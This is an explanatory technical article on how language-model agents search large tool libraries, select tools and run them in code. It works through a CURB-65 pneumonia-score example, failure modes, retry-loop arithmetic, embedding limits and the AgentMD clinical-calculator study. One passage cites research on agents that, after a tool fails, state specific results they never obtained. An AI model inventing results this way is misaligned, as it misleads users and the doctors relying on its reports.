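# How language-model agents go wrong when they search a large tool library, choose a tool and run it in code

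## How an agent finds, chooses and runs a tool

An AI agent is a program in which a language model acts on a request instead of only answering it in text. The model acts by calling tools, which are functions or services such as a weather lookup, a database query or a medical calculator. Each tool has a name, a description and a list of inputs. The tools available to an agent make up its tool library. Libraries have grown fast since the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to language models, arrived in November 2024. A year later, developers were routinely building agents with hundreds or thousands of tools, according to *Code execution with MCP*, a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

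A large tool library does not fit comfortably in a model's context window, the limited stretch of text that it can take in at once. The model needs a tool's definition in that window to call the tool. *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that the definitions of 58 tools from five workplace services, including GitHub and Slack, take up about 55,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before the user has typed anything. That is roughly 950 tokens per tool, so a thousand such tools would need close to a million. Anthropic also says that models start to choose worse when 30 to 50 tools are loaded. The agent therefore searches the library and loads only a few definitions. This adds a new way to fail, because the model cannot call a tool that the search did not find.

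### From request to result

The standard process uses embedding search. *AgentMD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a medical agent built roughly this way, and most other designs change one or two of the steps.

1. Before any request arrives, the developer runs a text about each tool through an embedding model, which turns the text into a list of numbers, and stores the lists in an index.
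2. When a request comes in, an embedding model turns it into a list of numbers as well.
3. The program compares the request's list with every tool's list. A common measure is the dot product: multiply the two lists position by position and add up the results. The k tools with the highest totals form the shortlist. In AgentMD, k is ten.
4. The language model reads the request and the shortlist and picks one or more tools. This is tool selection. A distractor is a tool on the shortlist that looks suitable but is not the right one.
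5. The model finds the input values in the request, or infers them.
6. The model writes code that passes those values to the tool.
7. A code interpreter runs the code and returns either the printed output or an exception, the error message that appears when code cannot continue.
8. After an exception, the model rewrites the code and runs it again, which makes a retry loop. After normal output, it writes its answer.

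Step 3 uses the similarity between two texts as a proxy for whether the tool suits the job. Two calculators for the same disease tend to have similar descriptions even when only one of them applies to the patient.

The loop in step 8 has a similar gap. According to *Code Interpreter*, OpenAI's guide to its tool for running Python, a model whose code fails to run can keep rewriting it "until it succeeds", which here means until it runs. After a failure, the model gets back an error message. The example in Anthropic's *Code execution tool* is a `NameError` for an undefined variable, with a return code of 1. Code that runs but prints a wrong number produces no such message, so nothing triggers another rewrite.

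### Tool search at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies now sell tool search as a feature. In both versions the model starts the search, whereas AgentMD's program searches automatically using the patient's record. In both, a developer sends the full library with each request but marks most tools as deferred, and the system keeps the definitions of those tools out of the context window until a search finds them.

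Anthropic's *Tool search tool* documents two built-in search methods. In one, the model writes a regular expression, a text pattern such as `.*weather.*`, and the system returns tools whose names, descriptions or inputs match it. In the other, the model writes an ordinary phrase and the system ranks tools by BM25, a standard keyword formula that gives more weight to rare words. Developers who want embedding search can supply it themselves. The library can hold up to 10,000 deferred tools, whose full definitions the system loads only after a search finds them. A search returns up to five tools by default, and the model chooses from those.

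The search therefore depends on the model guessing the right words. A pattern search for "weather" will miss a tool whose text mentions only forecasts. Anthropic states that a search with no match returns an empty list, while a pattern with a missing bracket produces an error message. An empty list at least gives the model a hint that something is wrong, but it gets no such hint when the search returns five plausible tools without the right one among them.

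With OpenAI's *Tool search*, developers group tools into namespaces, such as one for customer records, and the model at first receives only each group's name and description. When the model selects a group, the system loads the tools in it that the developer marked as deferred. OpenAI recommends fewer than ten functions per group and says it has trained its models mostly on searching groups and MCP servers. If a developer defers a single function outside any group, the model still receives its name and description from the start, so deferring it holds back little more than the list of inputs. Developers can also run the search in their own software, using any method. According to the guide, the drawback of deferred loading is that it "depends on finding the relevant tool."

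### Calling tools from code

In the older approach, the model calls one tool, reads the whole result, and then calls the next. This gets slow and expensive. In Anthropic's example, checking which of 20 employees overspent their travel budget takes 20 calls, which return more than 2,000 expense lines. All of those lines pass through the context window, and the model adds them up without running code.

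Alternatively, the model can write a short program that calls the tools. In Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, the model writes Python that runs in a sealed-off container. The code pauses at each tool call while the developer's software runs the tool, then continues with the result. The model receives only the final output, which in the budget example is the names of the two or three people who overspent. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a similar process in JavaScript, but the model must load any deferred tool before starting a program that needs it.

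Code is much better than a language model at adding up 2,000 numbers. But the model no longer sees those numbers, so if one of the tools returns amounts in cents where the code assumes dollars, the model won't see the odd values. The program could catch the mismatch if the model included a check for it. OpenAI advises calling tools directly when each result needs fresh judgement, or when the structure of the result isn't known in advance, so that the model can inspect it.

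A smaller drawback of calling tools from code is that Anthropic does not support strict mode for these calls. In direct calls, developers can turn on this mode to force the model's call to match the tool's list of inputs, which rules out misspelled input names. When the call is made from code, a misspelled name isn't caught until the interpreter runs it.

### A worked example: the pneumonia score CURB-65

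Doctors use CURB-65 to judge how dangerous a case of pneumonia is. A patient gets one point each for confusion, raised urea in the blood, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or more. Written as a tool, with the limits from the 2025 pneumonia guideline of NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance for the health service in England, the score might look like this:

```python
def curb65(confusion, urea, resp_rate, sys_bp, dia_bp, age):
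    score = 0
    if confusion: score += 1
    if urea > 7: score += 1          # mmol/L
    if resp_rate >= 30: score += 1
    if sys_bp < 90 or dia_bp <= 60: score += 1
    if age >= 65: score += 1
    return score
```

A 70-year-old arrives in hospital with pneumonia, clear-headed, with normal breathing and blood pressure. The laboratory report gives a blood urea nitrogen of 15 mg/dL. *Urea and the clinical value of measuring blood urea concentration* explains that laboratories in the US and a few other countries report only the nitrogen part of the urea, in milligrams per decilitre, while the rest of the world reports the whole molecule, in millimoles per litre. With the Merck Manuals' conversion factor of 0.357, 15 mg/dL becomes about 5.4 mmol/L. That is under the limit of 7, so the patient gets only one point, for age.

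Now suppose the agent copies the 15 from the report without converting it. The function expects mmol/L, and 15 is more than 7, so it returns a score of 2. The unit error has moved the patient up a risk group. Under NICE guidance, a score of 0 or 1 means a risk of death below 3%, and doctors should consider sending the patient home. A score of 2 means a risk of 3% to 15%, and the options are a virtual ward, same-day emergency care, hospital care at home or a hospital bed.

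This mistake is easy to make. NICE's own text puts "raised blood urea nitrogen" next to a limit in mmol/litre, which pairs the American name with the other unit. A limit of 7 mmol/L corresponds to about 19.6 mg/dL, so an agent that passes the mg/dL figure to a tool expecting mmol/L adds a false point for every reading above 7 and up to 19.6 mg/dL, a range that covers most healthy adults. Outside that range the agent gets the right score from the wrong number. The reverse mistake is arguably worse, because it can remove a point the patient should have had. Some versions of the tool will use the American limit of 20 mg/dL, and if the agent passes one of those a urea of 10 mmol/L, the patient loses the point.

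Add a second mistake: the model misremembers the input's name and writes `urea_level=15`. Python stops with an exception:

```
TypeError: curb65() got an unexpected keyword argument 'urea_level'
```

The model changes the name to `urea`, leaves the 15 alone and runs the code again, which prints 2. The exception named the bad argument but didn't mention its value, so the model fixed the harmless mistake, which had produced no score, and left the one that mattered. Anyone who skims the record will see an agent that hit an error, fixed it and got a clean result.

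The tool's definition could have made this error less likely but could not have ruled it out. A definition can require that `urea` be a number, but both 15 and 5.4 are numbers. Anthropic notes that such definitions specify what is structurally valid and cannot express the conventions a tool's inputs should follow. A range check would also be unlikely to catch the error, since 15 mmol/L is a believable reading in a patient with poor kidney function. Naming the input `urea_mmol_per_litre` would help the model use the right unit, though Python would still accept 15.

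### Four failures

The unit error is an input error. An agent can also get this patient's score wrong in three other ways, each of which needs a different fix.

The search may not return the right tool. For example, the shortlist might include the Pneumonia Severity Index (a longer score that also counts other illnesses) and a sepsis score, but not CURB-65. The model will then probably choose the best tool on the shortlist. A better model does not help much unless it detects that a tool may be missing and searches again.

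The model can also pick the wrong tool when CURB-65 is on the shortlist. The obvious distractor is CRB65, which leaves out urea and which NICE recommends outside hospital. The 70-year-old scores 1 on both, but that means intermediate risk on CRB65 and low risk on CURB-65, so the agent can return the correct number and still put the patient in a different risk group. Anthropic lists wrong tool selection and incorrect inputs as the most common failures, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`.

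The model can also pick CURB-65 but pass it wrong inputs, such as a value in the wrong units or one it made up. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, cites an earlier benchmark in which models tended to make up a plausible value when the request lacked one, instead of asking for it.

An agent can do everything right and still get a wrong answer because the tool itself is wrong. A small difference in wording is enough to cause this. A 2025 paper, *Correlation of Pneumonia Severity Index and CURB-65 Score with Neutrophil/Lymphocyte Ratio*, gives the CURB-65 criteria as a respiratory rate "exceeding 30" and an age "greater than 65", whereas NICE also gives the point at exactly 30 and exactly 65. A tool coded from the paper's wording would not give 65-year-olds the age point.

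Other researchers divide tool errors differently. Albayaydh and colleagues summarise two earlier lists, one with seven types of error and the other with four. Neither has a separate entry for cases where the search never returned the right tool. One list does include misreading the output, which can spoil an answer even when the other steps have gone well.

An interpreter tests whether code can run. Any of the four failures can trip it, but mostly by accident:

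| Failure | The interpreter returns an exception if | The code runs normally if |
|---|---|---|
| The search misses the right tool | the model calls a tool that it has not loaded | the model settles for another tool on the shortlist |
| The model picks the wrong tool | the values do not fit that tool's inputs | the model supplies what the wrong tool asks for |
| The model passes wrong inputs | a name is misspelled, a required input is missing, or a type breaks an operation | the unit is wrong, or the value is misread or invented |
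| The tool is wrong | the tool's own code crashes | a limit or formula is wrong |

Python catches some type errors but misses others. If the model passes the urea as the text `"15"`, the code stops with an error because Python can't compare text with a number. If it passes the confusion input as the text `"no"`, the code keeps running, but Python treats any non-empty text as true, so the patient wrongly gets a point for confusion.

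### Loud and silent failures

A loud failure produces an exception or another visible error, while a silent failure produces a normal-looking result with no error message. The CURB-65 unit error is a silent miscalculation, a type of silent failure in which the code runs and returns a wrong number.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, makes the same distinction. A renamed input counts as loud, because the call returns an error about an unknown argument, and a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent counts as quiet. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) defines silent failure more broadly, so the result need not be false. For example, a tool that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records has failed silently if the agent reports them as "the records" and nobody mentions the other 9,000.

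The misspelled name in the example caused an error because Python functions reject unknown argument names by default, but many web services don't. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports a test of 15 public research services, of which 11 gave a normal-looking answer to at least one plausible mistake, for instance by ignoring a filter with the wrong name. If CURB-65 ran as a service like that and assumed a urea of zero when it received none, it would ignore the misspelled `urea_level=15` and return a score of 1. That happens to be correct for the 70-year-old, but the same mistake would make the score one point too low for a patient whose urea really is high.

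Code that runs between the tool and the model can also hide errors from the model. When a tool fails during a programmatic call, Anthropic passes the error to the running code, which handles it. If the model wrote that code to skip failed lookups, the final total will look complete even though it omits them.

An agent can also see that a tool has failed without telling the user. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) distinguishes agents that respond to an error by reporting that the data is unavailable from agents that respond by stating a specific result they never obtained. A user who receives the invented result doesn't know to look for the data elsewhere.

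## What the mathematics says about errors across the steps

The four failures in the CURB-65 example happen at successive steps, and the agent has to avoid all of them. For a request that needs one tool, the chance that every step goes right is a product:

```
P(every step right) = P(right tool is on the shortlist)
                    × P(model picks it, if it is there)
                    × P(inputs are right, if the model picked it)
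                    × P(tool's code is right, if all of that went well)
```

With made-up success rates of 0.90, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.98 for the four steps, the product is about 0.75. The agent therefore goes wrong on about a quarter of requests, even though no step fails more than one time in ten. The product also can't exceed its smallest factor, so if a single search finds the right tool for 67% of requests, the agent can succeed on at most 67%, even with a perfect model.

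The share of correct answers can be a little higher than the product of the steps' success rates, because some mistakes don't change the answer. For example, a unit error in a urea reading is harmless if the reading is over the CURB-65 limit either way.

How often search and selection both succeed depends on how much their failures overlap. Suppose each succeeds on 90% of requests. Both then succeed on 81% if their failures are independent, 90% if they fail on the same vague requests, and 80% if they never fail on the same request. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) proves a bound on the error from multiplying separately measured accuracies. The bound depends on how strongly success at each step is associated with success at all the earlier ones.

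*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) measures the second and third factors together, counting a call as correct only if both the tool and its inputs are right. It scores each model once with a clean history and once with the model's own history, including its earlier mistakes. The clean-history score is the right one for the product formula. The gap between the two scores measures how much earlier mistakes lower accuracy on later calls.

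### Requests that need several tools

Planning a trip might take a calendar, a flight search, a hotel search and a payment tool. Recall@k is the share of the needed tools that appear among the first k results of a tool search, and completeness@k is the share of requests for which all of them appear there. If the tool search has an independent 0.9 chance of finding each of four needed tools, recall is 0.9 but completeness is only 0.9^4, or about 0.66, so about a third of requests start with at least one tool missing.

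Real searches don't miss tools independently. In *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, Zhang (2026) ran a small embedding model, bge-base, on 7,961 requests from the tool-search benchmark ToolRet. The third column below is the measured recall raised to the power of the number of tools, which would be the chance of finding every tool if misses were independent.

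| Tools needed | Recall@10 | Completeness@10 if independent | Completeness@10 measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.672 | 0.672 | 0.672 |
| 2 | 0.612 | 0.375 | 0.426 |
| 3 | 0.468 | 0.103 | 0.169 |
| 4 or more | 0.459 | at most 0.044 | 0.129 |

Assuming independence gives too pessimistic an estimate here, presumably because some requests are easy and the search finds every tool they need. The drop is still steep. Larger embedding models score higher on ToolRet, so the pattern matters more than the exact scores.

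In Zhang's follow-up test, an agent running DeepSeek-V3.2 nearly always failed when its shortlist lacked a tool the task required. The agent attempted 60 tasks in a simulated world of everyday apps, using only the 16 tools that a trained search method ranked highest. It succeeded on all 21 tasks with a complete shortlist and on 2 of the 39 others. Those 39 may have been harder, but the agent solved 26 of them when Zhang gave it exactly the tools they required.

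The same arithmetic applies to long runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that at 99% reliability per step, the chance of a flawless run falls below one half at 69 steps. The chance of completing the task can be higher, because an agent can notice an error and recover.

### What a retry loop does to silent errors

Suppose each attempt returns a correct result with probability `c`, returns a wrong result without raising an exception with probability `s`, and raises an exception with probability `l`, where `c + s + l = 1`. The loop retries after every exception and returns the result of the first run that doesn't raise one.

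The loop reaches the second attempt only if the first was loud, which has chance `l`, and the third only if both were loud, which has chance `l^2`. The chance of a silent error within `n` attempts is therefore

```
s + l·s + l^2·s + ... + l^(n-1)·s  =  s(1 - l^n)/(1 - l)
```

Putting `c` in place of `s` gives the chance of a correct answer. Retrying multiplies both by the same factor, so the wrong share of delivered answers stays at `s/(c + s)` however many attempts the loop makes. With `c` = 0.70, `s` = 0.10 and `l` = 0.20:

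| Attempts allowed | Correct | Silently wrong | No answer | Wrong share of delivered answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 0.840 | 0.120 | 0.040 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 0.868 | 0.124 | 0.008 | 12.5% |
| No limit | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0 | 12.5% |

Unresolved exceptions drop from 20% of requests to under 1%, and correct answers rise by 17 points. But silent errors, which don't appear in the error log, also rise by about a quarter, and an answer that reaches the user is no more likely to be correct than before.

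Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make the general version of this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. If a system keeps sampling answers until one passes an imperfect check, its accuracy can't exceed the chance that a passing answer is correct. In the example that cap is 87.5%, so this model can't match one that gets 90% right on its first try, however many answers it samples. Their check was a set of unit tests, which compare a program's output with known answers, while an interpreter only checks that the code runs.

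They also found that weaker models wrote more code that passed the tests but was wrong. The models they used, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are far behind those of December 2026, but *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) replicates the link between a model's accuracy and its rate of false passes.

A developer needs a better model or a better check to lower the wrong share. Suppose a check on the output catches half of the silent errors and rejects no correct answers. Each error it catches becomes loud, so `s` falls to 0.05 and `l` rises to 0.25. The wrong share drops to 6.7%, and three attempts now give 0.919 correct and 0.066 silently wrong. Retrying is much more useful when the loop has a better signal than exceptions alone.

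### When repairs are worse than first attempts

The calculation so far treats a repair as a fresh attempt with the same odds. Suppose instead that each attempt after an exception is correct with chance 0.50, silently wrong with chance 0.30 and loud with chance 0.20. Over three attempts:

```
silent errors   = 0.10 + 0.20 × (0.30 + 0.20 × 0.30) = 0.172
correct answers = 0.70 + 0.20 × (0.50 + 0.20 × 0.50) = 0.820
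```

The loop still leaves only 0.8% of requests without an answer, but 17% of the answers it delivers are wrong. Of the answers produced after an exception, 37.5% are wrong, compared with 12.5% of those from code that ran the first time. If repairs follow this pattern, an error that the agent hit and fixed is a reason to check the result.

Whether the agent should retry at all then depends on how much harm a wrong number does. Repairs yield five correct answers for every three silent errors, while first attempts yield seven correct answers for every silent error. If a silent error does three times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the first attempt is worth making, but after an exception the agent should stop and report the failure. Stroebl and colleagues found a similar pattern in their coding tests when they penalized wrong code that passed. The best number of attempts was often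 below ten, and for some weak models it was zero.

There is some evidence that repairs really are worse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites figures for SWE-agent, a coding agent, running the old model GPT-4: its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, proposes a cause, which is that the failed attempt stays in the context window and misleads the model. If the first attempt succeeds with chance `p0` and each later one with a lower chance `p1`, the chance of success within `K` attempts is

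```
p0 + (1 - p0) × [1 - (1 - p1)^(K-1)]
```

Yang applies this to a coding agent called Verdent, which fixed 76.1% of the software bugs in a benchmark on its first attempt and 81.2% within three. Independent attempts would have reached 98.6%. But this doesn't show that the context caused the gap, because the gap would also appear if the agent could not fix some bugs at all. Yang reports a similar gap for USEagent, which started every attempt afresh. It reached 49.5% within five attempts, while independent attempts would have reached 86.7%. Yang's formula also doesn't account for silent errors, since it treats every attempt as either a success or a visible failure.

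### Where the retry model fails

The wrong share stays constant only if every request has the same odds. Suppose half of the requests are easy (0.90 correct, 0.05 silent, 0.05 loud) and half are hard (0.50 correct, 0.15 silent, 0.35 loud). The averages are the same as before, but the wrong share rises from 12.5% after one attempt to 14.0% after three. It rises because seven in eight of the first retries are for hard requests, which go silently wrong more often, even though no retry is worse than a first attempt at the same request. Stroebl and colleagues point to the same effect in their data.

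The model can also repeat an error. If it writes the same faulty line every time, every attempt raises an exception, and three attempts do no better than one. Repeating a silent mistake is worse. In the CURB-65 example, the model corrected the input's name but kept the wrong unit, so the second attempt at that request was almost certain to be silently wrong, regardless of the average probability across requests.

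A similar problem arises when the search has missed the right tool. Then `c` is zero on every attempt, and retrying can only replace a crash with a wrong result that raises no error. If the wrong tool crashes half the time and otherwise runs, the agent delivers a wrong number in 50% of cases with one attempt and in 87.5% with up to three.

A loop that can return to the search step after an exception may escape this, because a new search can put the right tool on the shortlist and make `c` positive again.

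### The dimension limit on embedding search

Every list that an embedding model produces has the same number of entries, typically between several hundred and 4,096. Each list is a vector, a point in a space with that many dimensions, and the geometry of the space restricts which shortlists a search can return. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) ask how many dimensions, `d`, a search needs for every possible set of `k` items out of `n` to be the top result for some request. They scale all vectors to length 1 and require every item in the set to outscore every item outside it by at least `2g`, so that a little noise can't change the result.

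The proof counts how many requests fit into the space.

1. Take two different sets, S and T. Some item is only in S and another is only in T.
2. The request for S scores the first item higher by at least `2g`, and the request for T does the reverse. Since two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, this is possible only if the two requests are at least `2g` apart.
3. Balls of radius `g` around all the requests therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius `1 + g`.
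4. Volume grows with the `d`-th power of the radius, so the large ball has room for at most `(1 + 1/g)^d` small ones.

The number of possible sets can't exceed that figure, which gives

```
d ≥ log(number of sets of k items out of n) / log(1 + 1/g)
```

A library of 1,000 tools contains about 2.6 × 10^23 different sets of ten. With `g` = 0.1, the formula gives a minimum of 23 dimensions for this library and 33 for a library of 10,000 tools. Ordinary embedding models have many times more dimensions.

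This is a minimum and might not be enough. But Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, prove that a number of dimensions proportional to `k log(n/k)` is necessary and sufficient for a gap close to the largest possible, so the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the library's size.

If the search doesn't require a gap, the number of dimensions needed doesn't grow with the library. A shortlist of `k` tools needs at most `2k + 1` dimensions, or 21 for a shortlist of ten. But the gap that Bangachev and colleagues can guarantee in that case is too small to be useful, below 10^-66 for ten tools out of 1,000. A fixed number of dimensions therefore can't represent every set of top results if the library keeps growing and the search needs a usable gap, or if the sets are large compared with the number of dimensions. The popular summary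 leaves out these conditions.

Wang, Yin and colleagues, in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, also find that the exact requirement depends only on `k`. They add that the gap can be at most about `1/√k` for a large library. For sets of 100, that limit is about 0.1, so no number of dimensions could provide the gap of 0.2 in Weller and colleagues' example.

In the first of two kinds of test, Weller and colleagues used no text and adjusted the vectors directly. They added items until they could no longer make every pair the top two results for some request. They reached 120 items with 20 dimensions and 626 with 45. Extending the curve suggests a limit of about 4 million items for 1,024 dimensions. These figures depend partly on the training method, since Bangachev and colleagues needed far fewer dimensions with a different one.

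The second test, LIMIT, uses 50,000 short texts about what people like and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?", each with two right answers. The answers all come from 46 of the texts, and the questions cover nearly every pair of them. The best embedding model put 18.9% of the right answers in its top 100 results, while the keyword formula BM25 put 93.6% there. In a version with just the 46 texts, the best embedding model put 54.3% of the right answers in the top two. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 texts to read, answered every question correctly. BM25's advantage depended on the questions and texts sharing words, and its score on the small version fell by almost 90% when the researchers replaced words in the texts with synonyms.

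The number of dimensions can't explain the failure on the small version, because directly adjusted vectors solved it with only 12. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the full version. They kept the text vectors fixed, calculated the best possible vector for each question, and found a perfect one every time. Yet the two embedding models they tested ranked only 0.2% to 1.5% of the right answers in the top two, and at most 6.8% on new questions after extra training. The models failed because they couldn't turn the questions into the right vectors, even though the space had room for the right results.

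The dimension limit is therefore a minor worry for tool libraries. Ordinary embedding models have more than enough dimensions to pick shortlists of five or ten from thousands of tools. The theorem's condition is also stricter than an agent needs, because it covers every possible set of tools and requires the top results to match the set exactly. An agent that needs two tools can work from a shortlist of ten that contains both.

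The failure that Wikum and colleagues measured is more relevant. When a request needs both a calendar and a payment tool, the embedding model must place it at one point close to two unrelated descriptions. Searching for each tool separately avoids this. Geometry can't prevent a search from finding a single tool, because a request with the same vector as the tool would rank it first. The hard part is knowing what to search for. When Zhang had a language model split requests into parts before searching, recall@16 in the simulated apps rose from 0.190 to 0.417, but completeness only rose from 0.020 to 0.035. About half of the tools still missing supply an input, such as a login, to another needed tool that the search had found.

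## Clinical calculators: one pipeline measured from end to end

Few studies measure more than one step of an agent's work on the same requests. Jin and colleagues did so for AgentMD, which searches a library of 2,164 medical risk calculators, picks one and runs it in Python. The preprint appeared in February 2024 and the journal version in October 2025, but both used the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those models are far weaker than the models available in December 2026, so the success rates are out of date. The pattern of errors is more useful, because it shows how an agent can get a good final score despite choosing wrong tools.

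### How GPT-4 wrote the calculators

The library, RiskCalcs, comes from abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical papers. A keyword search returned 339,952 articles. GPT-3.5 picked out 33,033 that seemed to describe a new risk score, and GPT-4 wrote 24,190 draft calculators from them. Each draft contains a description of the patients the calculator suits, Python functions for computing the score and an explanation of each range of scores. GPT-4 then checked every draft against its abstract by answering six questions, such as whether the calculation relied on assumptions that the article did not support. 9% of the drafts passed all six.

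AgentMD builds the shortlist of ten with MedCPT, an embedding model for medical text. Jin and colleagues explain in their preprint that the index holds the original abstract for each calculator, not the description that GPT-4 wrote. An abstract reports a study and may contain little about when a doctor should use the score. The retry loop ends when the model writes a message that starts with "Summary:", so the model decides when the result is good enough. If the patient's record lacks an input, AgentMD is supposed to calculate the best and worst cases and report the range.

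### Scores on 350 questions

Jin and colleagues tested the agent on RiskQA, a set of 350 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question describes a patient and asks for a risk, such as the chance of death, without naming the calculator to use. For comparison, they also had the same models answer the questions by reasoning step by step without tools.

| Method | Chose the right calculator | Chose the right answer |
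|---|---|---|
| Top search result, no model | 72.3% | – |
| GPT-3.5 with the library | 66.3% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4 with the library | 82.3% | 87.7% |
| GPT-3.5 without tools | – | 32.1% |
| GPT-4 without tools | – | 40.9% |

GPT-3.5 selected the right calculator less often than a program that always took the top search result would have. The top result was right for 253 questions, while GPT-3.5, choosing from ten, was right for 232. GPT-4 was right for 288.

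GPT-3.5 also made errors after choosing the right calculator. It chose the right one for 232 questions but answered only 191 questions correctly in total, so at least 41 of those 232 ended in a wrong answer.

### Where GPT-4's wrong answers came from

GPT-4 chose the wrong calculator 62 times, and Jin and colleagues report in the preprint that 26 of those answers were right anyway. This breakdown does not appear in the main text of the journal article. Combined with the percentages above, it gives the whole picture:

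| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right calculator | 281 | 7 | 288 |
| Wrong calculator | 26 | 36 | 62 |
| Total | 307 | 43 | 350 |

With the right calculator, GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the questions correctly. Of its 43 wrong answers, 36 came after it chose the wrong calculator. Better code or more retries could therefore have fixed at most seven answers on this test, unless a retry led the agent to choose a different calculator.

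Multiplying the selection rate by the success rate after a correct choice gives 0.823 × 0.976, or about 80%. The measured overall success rate, 87.7%, is higher because it includes 26 correct answers that followed a wrong choice.

Some of the 62 wrong choices may have happened because the search didn't return the right calculator. The search must have put the right calculator among the ten for at least 82.3% of the questions, but we can't tell from the selection score how many of the wrong choices came from the search and how many from GPT-4.

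### Overlapping calculators or lucky answers?

Jin and colleagues think the 26 correct answers suggest that the results of different calculators overlap. This is plausible because the answer options are outcomes such as a chance of death, and two scores for the same disease could easily lead to the same option. The library may also contain several versions of one score, in which case some of the 62 choices were marked wrong only because they were a different version of the correct score.

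But a model can also pick the right option without a useful calculation. The prompt for the models without tools lists five options, A to E, so blind guessing would get about 12 of the 62 questions right, too few to explain the 26 correct answers. GPT-4 without tools answered 40.9% of all the questions correctly, and at that rate it would get about 25 of the 62. GPT-4 was therefore about as accurate with a wrong calculator as with none. One would expect this if the model often ignored a result that matched none of the options and answered from general knowledge.

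The comparison isn't conclusive, because the 62 questions may be harder than average. If so, GPT-4 would have done worse on them without tools, and the wrong calculators must have helped. Running GPT-4 without tools on just those questions would test this.

Other evidence suggests that several calculators can suit the same patient. In *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support*, Wan, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked nine models to choose among 35 popular calculators. They kept similar calculators, such as CURB-65 and the Pneumonia Severity Index, out of the same question. Even so, reviewers judged that some of the "wrong" choices might also have been appropriate. Two medical trainees who answered 100 of the questions gave the same answer on only 69. They scored 90% and 69%, and the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 66%. The choice of calculator is therefore partly a matter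 of judgement. Suitable calculators may give different risk estimates for the same patient, but Wan and colleagues tested only which calculator was chosen.

The explanation matters because real requests have no answer options. If the agent picks the wrong calculator, a doctor who asks for a patient's risk will receive whatever number that calculator returns. If all 26 answers depended on the options, GPT-4's accuracy on open questions would be 80% at best, because only 281 of its 350 answers came from the right calculator.

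### What the 87.7% leaves out

RiskQA can't detect faulty tools, because Jin and colleagues built its questions only from calculators that reviewers had found correct in both the calculation and the interpretation of the score. Three annotators reviewed 100 calculators, half of them the most cited in the library and half a random sample. They rated the calculation fully correct in 83 and partly correct in 8. Excluding the faulty calculators sets the last factor of the product formula, the chance that the tool's code is right, close to 1. In ordinary use the agent searches all 2,164 calculators, most of which nobody has checked.

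The questions are also tidier than a real patient's record. GPT-4 wrote each patient description from a set of inputs for a known calculator, so the description should contain every value that the calculator needs. The description probably also uses words similar to the calculator's, which makes the search easier.

The researchers tested the calculations separately. GPT-4 made up five sets of inputs for each of the 100 calculators, AgentMD ran them, and an annotator worked out the same results by hand or with an online version of the calculator. The results disagreed in 42 of the 500 cases, or 8.4%. According to the preprint, the annotator used an online version for only 87 of the 458 matches. For the other 371, the annotator worked from the same abstract that GPT-4 had read. If a limit is loosely worded in the abstract, both calculations can contain the same mistake and still match.

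Jin and colleagues also wrote 100 harder sets of inputs for ten randomly chosen calculators, including values close to decision boundaries. The pass rate fell to 84%, which means the failure rate almost doubled, from 8.4% to 16%. They nevertheless call the pass rate "slightly lower" and broadly consistent with the first result. The 16% figure is uncertain because two bad calculators out of ten could account for all the failures.

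A drop near boundaries makes sense, because a function with "more than 30" in place of "30 or more" is wrong only at exactly 30, and ordinary test values will usually miss that.

### Notes from a real emergency department

Jin and colleagues also ran AgentMD on 698 notes from the emergency department at Yale. Three physicians chose 16 common calculators, few enough for the model to read all at once, so this test had no search step. For each calculator, two physicians then reviewed the five patients AgentMD had ranked as most at risk, for a total of 80 patient-calculator pairs.

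The physicians judged the patient eligible for the calculator in 80.6% of pairs and ineligible in 10.6%. Among the eligible and partly eligible pairs, they rated 52.3% of the calculations fully correct and 28.5% partly correct. So about 47% of all pairs had both an eligible or partly eligible patient and a fully correct calculation.

This figure is hard to generalise because the researchers picked patients from the top of the ranking. A mistake that adds points moves a patient up, so the top five probably contain more of these mistakes than the rest of the notes do. A mistake that removes points moves a patient down, so the test can't show how many high-risk patients the agent missed.

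Two calculators scored below 60% overall because AgentMD made wrong assumptions about missing values. One was the HEART score, which estimates the risk of a serious heart problem in patients with chest pain. The other was the Canadian C-Spine Rule, which helps doctors decide whether an injured patient needs a neck scan. If a note doesn't mention whether the patient can turn their head, the doctor may have found nothing wrong or may not have checked. AgentMD was designed to give a range in such cases, but the model did not reliably do so.

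In a larger test, Jin and colleagues used 9,822 admission notes from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, to check whether the agent's results predicted deaths in hospital better than GPT-4 did by itself. Of the 604 calculators they could compare, 113 did better. Many of the others may measure a different risk, so not beating GPT-4 here isn't necessarily a fault. But the researchers picked out the 113 using the same patients, so some of them probably did better by chance.

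### Purpose-built tools and freshly written code

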